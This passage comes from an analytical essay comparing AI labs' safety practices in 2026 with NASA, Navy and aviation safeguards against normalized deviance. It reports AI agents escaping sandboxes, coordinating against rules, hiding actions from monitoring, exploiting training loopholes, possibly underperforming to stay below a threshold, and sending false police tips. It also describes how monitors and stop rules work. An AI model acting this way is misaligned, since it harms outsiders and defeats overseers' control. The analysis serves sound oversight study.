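| OpenAI allows itself to relax requirements (Apr 2025) | Looser | Possible releases by rivals, named in the clause | Drift |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (Feb 2026) | Looser | Competitors' progress | Drift |
| Anthropic publishes regular risk reports (from Feb 2026) | Stricter | Part of the same revision | Unclear |
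| OpenAI promises to report misalignment (Sep 2026) | Stricter | The July breach and later discoveries | Learning |
| OpenAI requires a safety review at each stage (Nov 2026) | Stricter | The year's incidents | Learning |

By this test, both companies' standards drifted until the summer of 2026, when at least OpenAI began to learn. But the test cannot distinguish drift from deliberate choice, because either can lead a company to follow its competitors. Deliberate choice better describes the two policy changes, because OpenAI and Anthropic knowingly wrote their concessions to competition into published policies, where anyone could object to them.

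The stricter changes are also ambiguous evidence of learning. They followed safety findings, but those findings had also become headlines and political problems, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have made the same promises. A rule that became stricter after a finding nobody outside the company knew about would be better evidence, but outsiders would rarely hear of one.

Small wording changes can mislead anyone who scores revisions mechanically. In February 2026, Anthropic amended a commitment in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 to cover "all future frontier models" above a certain capability instead of "all future models". Read alone, this change narrows the promise, but Anthropic explained that it was restoring the wording of the original commitment, made with Opus 4.5, which a reader could check against the earlier card.

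### A threshold with a number

Anthropic's policy does include one numerical limit. It concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research, not misbehavior, but it shows how a company can check itself against a written limit. The threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. In September, the company said that its measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, it again said that the threshold had not been met.

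Mowshowitz disputed this. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He also cited a point estimate of 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28 and 32 of 100 repeated calculations coming out at 2 or more. He argued that Anthropic could not confidently claim to be below the limit with figures like these. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, though he considered the two reasonably close.

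The day after the release, Anthropic stated in an update to its filing for a public share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one was only about the current model, but the policy's words "observe or expect" covered both. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the released model to stay below the limit, because an earlier version had been better at AI research, though that could have an innocent explanation.

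Because Anthropic had written the number down, an outsider could compare it with the evidence and say exactly where he disagreed. Nobody could do the same for sandbox escapes, because Anthropic has not announced what rate would be too high.

### People who left

Only insiders hear the discussions behind system cards and policies. Barkett and colleagues point to three people who left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who had led its work on alignment, complained in May that safety had come second to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he had resigned after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly while trying to build artificial general intelligence. William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September that, for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's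 most advanced models.

Barkett and colleagues believe that several such accounts describe standards eroding as one uneventful release followed another. The accounts from Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders fit that description only loosely. Leike complained about priorities and Kokotajlo about trust. Saunders comes closest, because he described a known weakness that the company tolerated while nothing happened, but it involved security rather than misbehavior by a model.

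In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. Mowshowitz credits him with setting off the wave of resignations that followed. The warning is weak evidence about normalization of deviance, because someone could believe it while working at a company that investigated every anomaly properly.

David Robinson's account is more useful because he saw OpenAI's safety reports being written for one model after another, the experience someone would need to notice a moving baseline. In three and a half years at the company, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches, including the card for GPT-6 Astra. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to achieve the necessary care.

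Robinson blamed much of the problem on a lack of expertise. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping airplanes or nuclear reactors safe. People from those industries would have known the history of the O-rings and the foam. He conceded that the need for such care was new, because the systems had become much more dangerous in only six months. He did not publicly describe a particular anomaly that OpenAI's staff had first treated as serious and later as routine, so his complaint could fit a company whose standards slipped or a young one whose standards were never high enough.

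OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That was true that autumn, but OpenAI did not address Robinson's point about expertise. Joshua Achiam, who still worked there, agreed with the core of Robinson's critique, that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI, and called it "substantial and correct". He also described Robinson as sober and well-reasoned, and said he had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk.

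People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff. If 20 people out of 1,000 are alarmed and only they speak publicly, the public will hear only alarmed accounts, whether the other 980 are complacent or have good reason to feel safe. Some who leave also had strong views about AI risk before they joined. Silence is also a poor guide to what staff think, because until 2024, as Vox reported that May, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it or risk losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign.

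According to Vaughan's theory, people who have accepted deviance as normal will sincerely report that nothing is wrong, as NASA's managers did. Current employees would therefore make confident statements whether their company was safe or had drifted. The most informative testimony comes from people who have something to lose by giving it. Achiam's agreement is stronger evidence than another resignation would be, because he was criticizing his own employer's practices and had no departure to justify.

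## Safeguards inside the organization

After resigning from OpenAI, David Robinson wrote that AI developers should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz agrees but adds that people determined to get around a rule will always find a way. Barkett and colleagues also expect little from extra rules alone.

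NASA had plenty of rules in 1986, but they did not prevent the Challenger disaster. A useful safeguard has to change how people make decisions about anomalies, for instance by holding them to a fixed standard or by giving the decision to someone who has no schedule to meet. Several organizations have tried such safeguards, with mixed results.

### Going back to the original standard

The most direct remedy is to compare every anomaly with the standard that applied before any exceptions, and to let people accept an anomaly only if they understand its cause. Under this rule, Thiokol's engineers could not have used a calculated limit of 0.090 inches to justify O-ring erosion in 1984. They would have had to explain why the joint did not seal reliably, redesign it, or persuade NASA to change the requirement openly.

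NASA came close to applying this rule in 2005. On the first flight after the 2003 *Columbia* accident, a large piece of foam came off the fuel tank. It missed the orbiter, and the crew landed safely. NASA still did not fly another shuttle for almost a year, and it removed that section of foam from later tanks. Before the accident, managers would probably have found the safe landing reassuring.

The rule works only if someone enforces it when an anomaly looks familiar. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and officials who knew about it did not disclose it. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. This reasoning resembles NASA's use of "in-family" for foam strikes, although OpenAI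 was deciding what to publish rather than whether to continue.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had not covered, and the company paused access. It turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This is much stricter than continuing to use a model because nothing bad has happened. However, tests built from known failures can only show whether those failures have stopped, not why they occurred.

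Anthropic has applied the rule most fully to its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practices. By the spring of 2026, it was producing environments faster than its reviewers could check them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April, it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments it was using. It wrote a specification that every environment had to meet and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks. It reinstated those only after staff had fixed and re-certified them.

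Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Strict standards for environments are of limited use if reviewers can easily dismiss warnings.

The rule probably transfers best to training environments, because engineers can inspect an environment and find the loophole, much as they could take a booster apart. They cannot yet inspect a model this way to explain its tendency to deceive. Every leading model cheats sometimes, so a developer that refused to accept any unexplained misbehavior would release nothing. A more workable version might keep the strict rule for serious misbehavior, such as leaving the sandbox, and require numerical limits for everything else, set before testing.

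### An authority outside the program

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. It would control the technical requirements, have sole power to grant waivers, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under this arrangement, the shuttle program could not have relabeled the October 2002 foam strike as an "action" without the authority's agreement.

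NASA set up a version of this, and later spread the role among engineering, safety and medical officers whose funding did not come from the programs they reviewed. An early test came in 2006, before the second flight after *Columbia*, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both voted against launching because foam could still come off another part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing partly that a delay would increase schedule pressure on later flights. Because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the orbiter were damaged, the two officials did not appeal, and the shuttle flew safely.

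The flight's success does not prove that Griffin was right, just as earlier flights did not prove that the O-rings were safe. The authority also turned out to be weaker than a veto. But the objection reached the head of the agency, who had to accept the risk personally. Neither happened with the objections of *Challenger*'s engineers.

NASA faced a harder test with Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the station. Some of its thrusters had failed on an uncrewed flight in 2022, and in June 2024 five failed as it approached the station with a crew of two. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely, but NASA was not convinced that anyone could predict how the thrusters would behave. In August, NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty, and its leaders cited *Challenger* and *Columbia* as reasons for caution. The astronauts returned in a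 SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

That decision is good evidence that NASA had learned to stop, though having a second spacecraft available made stopping much easier. The decision to launch is evidence that it had not. In February 2026, NASA published its investigation and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, criticized earlier inquiries into Starliner's faults for stopping before they found the cause. An independent authority can help only if it insists on an explanation, and NASA had such an authority in place when it let astronauts fly without an explanation for the faults.

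AI developers have bodies that resemble this authority, but most are weaker. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the group "may" review the company's judgments about whether a model's protections are sufficient. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, and that Google DeepMind relies on internal councils.

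Barkett and colleagues argue that safety staff should report through a separate chain and be able to delay or halt a release without being overridden by managers who want to ship. A developer could set this up fairly easily, since it mostly requires funding and sign-off authority, but finding the staff would be harder. NASA could appoint engineers who had spent decades on spacecraft, while most people who understand a new AI model well are the ones building it.

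### The Navy's submarine program

The most successful safeguard of this kind may be SUBSAFE. The US Navy began the program after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy concluded that a pipe had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface.

The Navy's SUBSAFE program covers only the parts that keep the sea out of a submarine and let the submarine recover from flooding. For those parts, the Navy demands "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements, tests or inspections that someone else can verify. If the record for a weld is missing, the Navy treats the weld as uncertified, even if an experienced engineer is confident that it is sound. Auditors inspect shipyards as well as submarines, and a certificate lapses unless crews and yards maintain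 the evidence for it. Program managers control cost and schedule, but they can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has already accepted.

By its own count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, *Scorpion*, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification when it sank in 1968. At the earlier rate of about one every three years, the Navy would have lost about 20 more by now. That comparison overstates the program's effect, because many of the early losses were primitive boats, and submarines would have become safer anyway. But the Navy has not lost a certified submarine in more than six decades, which is hard to explain without giving SUBSAFE some credit.

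The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held the Navy up as a model for NASA. It noted that SUBSAFE's requirements were clear and that the Navy granted few waivers. It also reported that the Navy's nuclear propulsion organization had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident, while NASA had done little to use its past failures to train engineers.

SUBSAFE depends on a boundary narrow enough to inspect completely, on parts that behave the same way after inspection, and on a customer that can refuse delivery. A trained model meets none of these conditions, but the sandbox around it meets the first reasonably well. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify, before every evaluation, that the sandbox has no internet access. The testers should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that each task is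 solvable.

OpenAI tests its containment in a similar way. After suspending the training of its most capable models in September 2026, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

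Under SUBSAFE's standard, an unverified repair would not count. The Navy also has an advantage that no AI developer can copy, because an AI model, unlike seawater, may search for weak points. A sandbox that held last month's model may not hold a more capable one, so developers would have to recertify it whenever they changed the model inside.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

The night before *Challenger* launched, Thiokol's engineers found that they had to prove the flight unsafe. A safety case instead requires the people who want to proceed to make a sound argument that the system is safe, and the system should not run if nobody can. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries.

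Britain has relied on safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the explosion of the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But safety cases can fail badly. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The safety case was therefore based on the false assurance from past success that it was meant to prevent.

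OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behavior that is harder to predict than that of an airplane or a reactor.

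According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation should cover the model's alignment training, containment and monitoring. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. OpenAI would also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if someone found a new problem that could undermine the argument, such as a security hole. The company said it was still putting these guidelines into practice. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

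OpenAI has added requirements for some of the other stages. It introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra before broader internal use, and the stage-by-stage safety reviews followed in November. Mowshowitz had written in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he was unsure the training guidelines would be enough, but OpenAI would be "miles ahead" if it fully implemented them.

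These guidelines directly address the reversed burden of proof. Their value will depend on whether a safety case ever fails. If every team that writes one gets permission to proceed, outsiders will struggle to tell a careful company from one that is only filling in forms. Reviewers could make such failures more likely by asking teams to state, before training starts, which findings would refute their argument.

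### Dissent in writing

The engineers' objections to launching *Challenger* never reached top officials. Barkett and colleagues would require staff to document safety objections formally, answer them in writing and pass them upward without going through managers under production pressure.

NASA adopted a formal process for dissenting opinions after *Columbia*, and the two objections to the 2006 launch went on the record. The Navy's nuclear propulsion organization goes further by requiring managers to examine a proposal critically themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion. The *Columbia* board singled out this practice for praise.

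OpenAI's training guidelines contain a version of this. A member of another team would have to look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent report. The training team would have to respond. Assigning someone to disagree removes much of the social penalty for dissent, because colleagues know it is that person's job. But the report can easily become a formality, particularly if its author expects to join the training team later. An assigned critic is also unlikely to have the kind of firsthand knowledge that Boisjoly had from handling the damaged parts.

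Voluntary objections are therefore still necessary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any OpenAI employee can now flag misalignment for investigation and ask the company to disclose it, though technical staff make the decision. Employees can also apply to read the raw transcripts during an investigation.

Whether people use these channels depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in the same week that Robinson resigned. Even when a company has good grounds for a dismissal, staff who don't know them may become more careful about what they put in writing. Building the trust that the procedure needs would take a developer much longer than copying the procedure itself.

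### Stopping by default

Each of the safeguards above relies on someone deciding to stop. Another approach is to stop by default when nobody decides or the evidence is unclear. OpenAI introduced such a rule after the Hugging Face breach and described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Detectors continuously read a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automatic investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring finds concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

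OpenAI's rule is strong because responders can continue only if they show that the behavior did not happen. It is not enough that the behavior is familiar or has done no harm so far. The launch constraint that Lawrence Mulloy placed on the shuttle in 1985 also made stopping the default at NASA, but he could waive it by finding that new damage was within past experience.

The rule covers training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. That expense gives OpenAI a reason to trim the coverage as people forget what happened in July.

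When OpenAI replayed the July attack, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that attack, so the replay was not a fair test.

The escape of 20 September was a better test because nobody had planned it. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing it three minutes later. Under the rule, the run should have stopped about 45 minutes after the breach unless someone had shown the alert to be false. If it continued for two hours after detection, as California alleges, responders missed the limit by about an hour and a half. They may have judged the alert not serious enough for the rule to apply, but that would be hard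 to justify for an actual escape to the internet. OpenAI has said it is working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

Anthropic uses a faster default in its high-risk environments, where a classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. When the classifier flags an attempt during an evaluation, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A mistaken block ends one task instead of a whole training run, so staff have less reason to resent it. But ending tasks one by one can hide a pattern, so if software stops a thousand agents from escaping, someone still has to find out why so many tried.

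US agencies have since recommended similar defaults. In October 2026, three of them published voluntary practices that include shutdown policies for unintended activity and monitor failures, and checks of every containment layer before a restart, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also advise developers to resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. That condition is weak, since NASA's senior leaders were satisfied with the risk when Challenger launched in January 1986.

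### The June alert, tested against each safeguard

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue even though responders had traced a scanning alert to agents misusing Artifactory. The table shows what each safeguard would probably have done if it had been in place.

| Safeguard | Effect on 27 June | Would the evaluation have stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Original standard | Responders would have compared the message board with the ban on contact between agents, and could not have explained it | Yes |
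| Independent authority | None, unless on-call staff had referred the alert to it | Uncertain |
| Certified sandbox | The route to other systems would have voided the certificate | Yes |
| Safety case | The finding would have contradicted the claim that the agents were isolated | Yes, if the requirement covered evaluations |
| Written dissent | Staff would have recorded any objection, but nobody is known to have made one | Probably not |
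| Default to stop | Responders would have had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false | Yes, if the alert was serious enough to trigger the rule |

The default to stop looks like the simplest way to have changed the decision, because the scanning was real and nobody could have shown that the alert was false. But agents also scan during cybersecurity tests, so a responder might have marked the alert as a false positive because the behavior was expected. To prevent this, the rule would have to count an alert as false only when the event did not occur, not when it seems harmless. The present rule also covers only likely violations of a critical boundary, and a scan might not have qualified until someone noticed the message board.

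The independent authority would have done little by itself. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not learn about the message board in June, and an authority that relied on the same reports would not have learned about it either. It would have needed a rule that certain findings be sent to it automatically. The severity levels that OpenAI is developing should work this way for behavior such as unauthorized coordination between agents. According to its technical report on the breach, OpenAI will also specify who can pause work and who can approve a restart.

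Certification might have prevented the run. An OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet in May, so under a system like SUBSAFE the sandbox would have lost its certificate a month before the alert. This assumes the team would have reported what it saw to whoever kept the certificates.

Stopping on 27 June would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face. The repairs OpenAI made before restarting on 7 July held for only about a day, and an earlier stop might have led to the same repairs and the same escape. Requiring staff to understand the cause of an anomaly before accepting it might have prevented the escape. Before the restart, someone would have had to explain why the agents kept looking for a way out, as well as how they had found one.

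### Too many anomalies and too few explanations

Shuttle engineers examined a handful of damaged joints after each flight, but AI developers face too many cases of misbehavior for any staff to examine one by one. This makes it harder to rely on any safeguard that ends with a human judgment.

A hypothetical example shows how false alarms affect a policy of stopping by default. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and agents cross a boundary in 10 of them. A monitor catches all 10 but also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless tasks. Responders then receive about 1,010 alerts a day, of which 1 percent are real, so a responder who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99 percent of the time. If each alert takes 30 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 505 hours a day, which would require 63 people on eight-hour shifts.

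Better monitors reduce this problem, and OpenAI designed its layers of automatic investigators to do so. But the people who tune these systems face a version of the same choice, because each adjustment that removes false alarms may also remove a few real ones. Reviewers at Anthropic have already dismissed correct warnings.

Unclear causes are a deeper problem. In a radio and podcast interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Robinson called alignment a scientific problem rather than an engineering one because "we don't know how" to solve it. When an anomaly's cause is unclear, a rule that people must understand it before accepting it can either stop work for a very long time or lead people to settle for a shallower understanding.

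Anthropic's response to its own incidents shows how a conscientious company can resume risky work with better safeguards before it fully understands what went wrong. After finding that its models had broken into real systems, it paused external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. By 31 August, it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training with stronger sandboxes and real-time monitoring, though it wrote that its study of why the models had behaved this way was unfinished. It suspected motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing it is in a simulation, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow goal.

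Anthropic's restart was more careful than OpenAI's on 7 July, because Anthropic had added several layers of protection and said openly what it did not know. But it still restarted before it understood the cause. Restarting can be justified if the new layers work regardless of what the model intends. It would be a sign of drift if the next incident led to another layer, another restart and another unfinished study.

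Anthropic has evidence about one likely cause from an experiment in which it rewarded a model for using loopholes. The experiment used 80 real training environments, and Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less in the same simulations. This supports the decision to freeze and repair environments in April, and suggests that money spent on finding causes can be worthwhile even when the explanation stays incomplete. Anthropic had also noticed a symptom in February, when a model in training began writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from before the habit appeared.

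### Safety staff on the company's payroll

Everyone who operates these safeguards works for the company whose work they may have to stop. The safeguards can still be useful. The Navy pays its own submarine auditors, and NASA employed the two officials who voted against the 2006 launch. But the Navy earns nothing by sending a submarine to sea early, whereas an AI developer may lose customers each week a model is late, and its safety staff may own shares in the company.

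A company can change some of these incentives. OpenAI's guidelines would make the senior leader of a training run personally responsible for its safety case and its response to incidents, and would count both in performance reviews. This should help if reviewers reward people for stopping a run, but if they mainly penalize incidents, leaders will have a reason to classify fewer events as incidents.

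Leaders can also reassign staff. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had returned by early summer. This is strong evidence that management was willing to give up something for safety, and Anthropic made the decision before the July incidents made it easy to defend. By its own account, though, Anthropic had overlooked evaluations, particularly those that outside testers ran, and its models broke into real systems during evaluations.

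Competition limits how long any company will keep doing this alone. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. They cited the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI had accepted that disadvantage without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, the Greek news site InfoCom reported. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

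## Safeguards from outside the organization

A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI did in September 2026, puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that continue. Airlines and nuclear plants face the same problem, and outsiders have long had the power to investigate them, inspect them or shut them down. Some of these arrangements only expose drift, while others also reduce the competitive pressure behind it. Reducing that pressure matters more if developers see the danger and continue because their rivals do.

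### Accident investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, and major accidents in other kinds of transport. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. Its investigators can subpoena records and witnesses, and the board publishes its findings, a probable cause and recommendations. It cannot fine anyone or change regulations. Federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives engineers less reason to fear talking to investigators.

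By the board's own count, regulators and companies have adopted more than 80 percent of the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations, but the board cannot require them to do so. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Eighteen months later, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still urging Congress to end a standoff over safety reforms (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

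Accident investigators need to be independent of the regulator as well as of industry, because the regulator's own conduct may be among the causes. The National Transportation Safety Board was part of the Department of Transportation until 1975, when Congress made it a separate agency. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that reviewed cyberattacks, did not have this independence. The Department of Homeland Security created it in 2022, and the panel sharply criticized Microsoft's security in 2024. In January 2025, the department dismissed the panel's members while they were studying a major hack of telephone companies.

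OpenAI set the terms of the six-day inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, so the investigators lacked most of the NTSB's powers. They could not run the experimental model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

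Two bills in Congress would create something closer to the NTSB. Senator Edward Markey's would set up a five-member board that has subpoena power and issues public reports, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board could also examine near misses. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 18 November 2026, would place a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board's reviews would not assign liability and would need a majority vote to start.

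Markey's design protects independence better, since the House version would repeat the arrangement that let the department dismiss the earlier panel. Requiring a vote before each investigation is another weakness, because members could decline an awkward case. A rule that certain events always lead to an investigation would prevent that. Both bills concentrate on cyber incidents, so a model that deceived its users without breaking into anything might never qualify for investigation.

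Neither bill has become law. Either board could still question OpenAI's on-call staff about why they let the evaluation continue on 27 June, which no outsider has done so far.

### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

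The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report such events, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it still operates. NASA analysts remove the names before they share a report. The FAA may not use reports to punish people, except over accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of it another way.

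NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. That is good evidence that pilots trust the system, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, because nobody can observe how safe American aviation would have been without it. The number of reports also can't show how often a hazard occurs, since reporting is voluntary.

Collecting warnings is of little use unless someone acts on them. After the collision in Washington, the NTSB searched existing flight data for near misses between airliners and helicopters at that airport. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, when the aircraft came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to data of this kind before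 the collision, but events this frequent are easy to treat as normal at a busy airport.

AI has no equivalent system. Markey's bill includes voluntary, anonymized reporting of near misses in cybersecurity. Inside the companies, the closest equivalent is a whistleblowing channel. OpenAI has had an anonymous line since 2024, and its legal, compliance, employee relations and security teams handle reports of potential violations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, calls the company's policy the most comprehensive among leading developers.

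However, such a channel mainly suits someone who thinks a colleague has done something wrong. Pilots use NASA's system to report hazards and their own mistakes, often without accusing anyone. That suits normalization of deviance better, because people may have stopped thinking of an anomaly as wrong but could still describe it as odd. An AI version would need to be run by an organization that neither employs the staff nor regulates their employer, and it would need real protection for people who report.

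In October 2026, the White House ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to disclose all known "rogue AI" incidents immediately. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) links the order to two incidents at Anthropic, in which an agent tried to fill in visa applications and sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic told the governments involved months afterward, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in old logs. Compulsory disclosure helps victims, but it also gives a company a reason not to search its logs thoroughly. Confidential reports from staff would be harder for management to avoid.

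### Certification and the door plug

Unlike an investigator, a regulator can refuse permission in advance. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the 737 MAX crashes showed how delegating those checks to manufacturers could fail.

In December 2020, Congress changed how the FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers' employees by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with them face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS. The law also protects their whistleblowers and ordered an expert review of manufacturers' safety culture. It kept delegation, on the assumption that the FAA could supervise it better.

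On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Boeing's workers had opened the panel, called a door plug, to repair some rivets. They put it back without the four bolts that held it in place and kept no record of removing it. In June 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that the FAA's inspections and audits had not adequately addressed repeated, systemic problems in how Boeing's factory recorded the removal of parts.

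The blowout was a production failure, while the 2020 law was mainly about design, so it doesn't show that the new certification rules failed. It does suggest that reforms tend to repair the fault that caused the last disaster. Seven weeks after the blowout, and more than three years after the law passed, the expert panel that Congress had ordered reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety.

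The FAA's response was more forceful than anything it had done before the second MAX crash. It limited Boeing to 38 MAX airplanes a month, which removed much of the incentive to rush. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of the airplanes' final safety certificates again, a task the FAA had taken over in 2019, and in October it raised the limit to 42. The FAA may have good evidence for both decisions, but such restrictions tend to loosen as a run of safe deliveries grows longer, unless the regulator requires proof that the cause is gone.

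No US agency certifies AI models. The proposed FRONTIER Act would create an official in the Commerce Department who could license independent organizations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." The assessors would work for separate organizations, which improves on Boeing's arrangement, but if developers chose and paid them, assessors who gave unfavorable assessments might lose clients. The threshold for suspension is also very high, and OpenAI's message boards in May 2026 would hardly have looked like an imminent catastrophe.

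The bill has moved slowly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its main author, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

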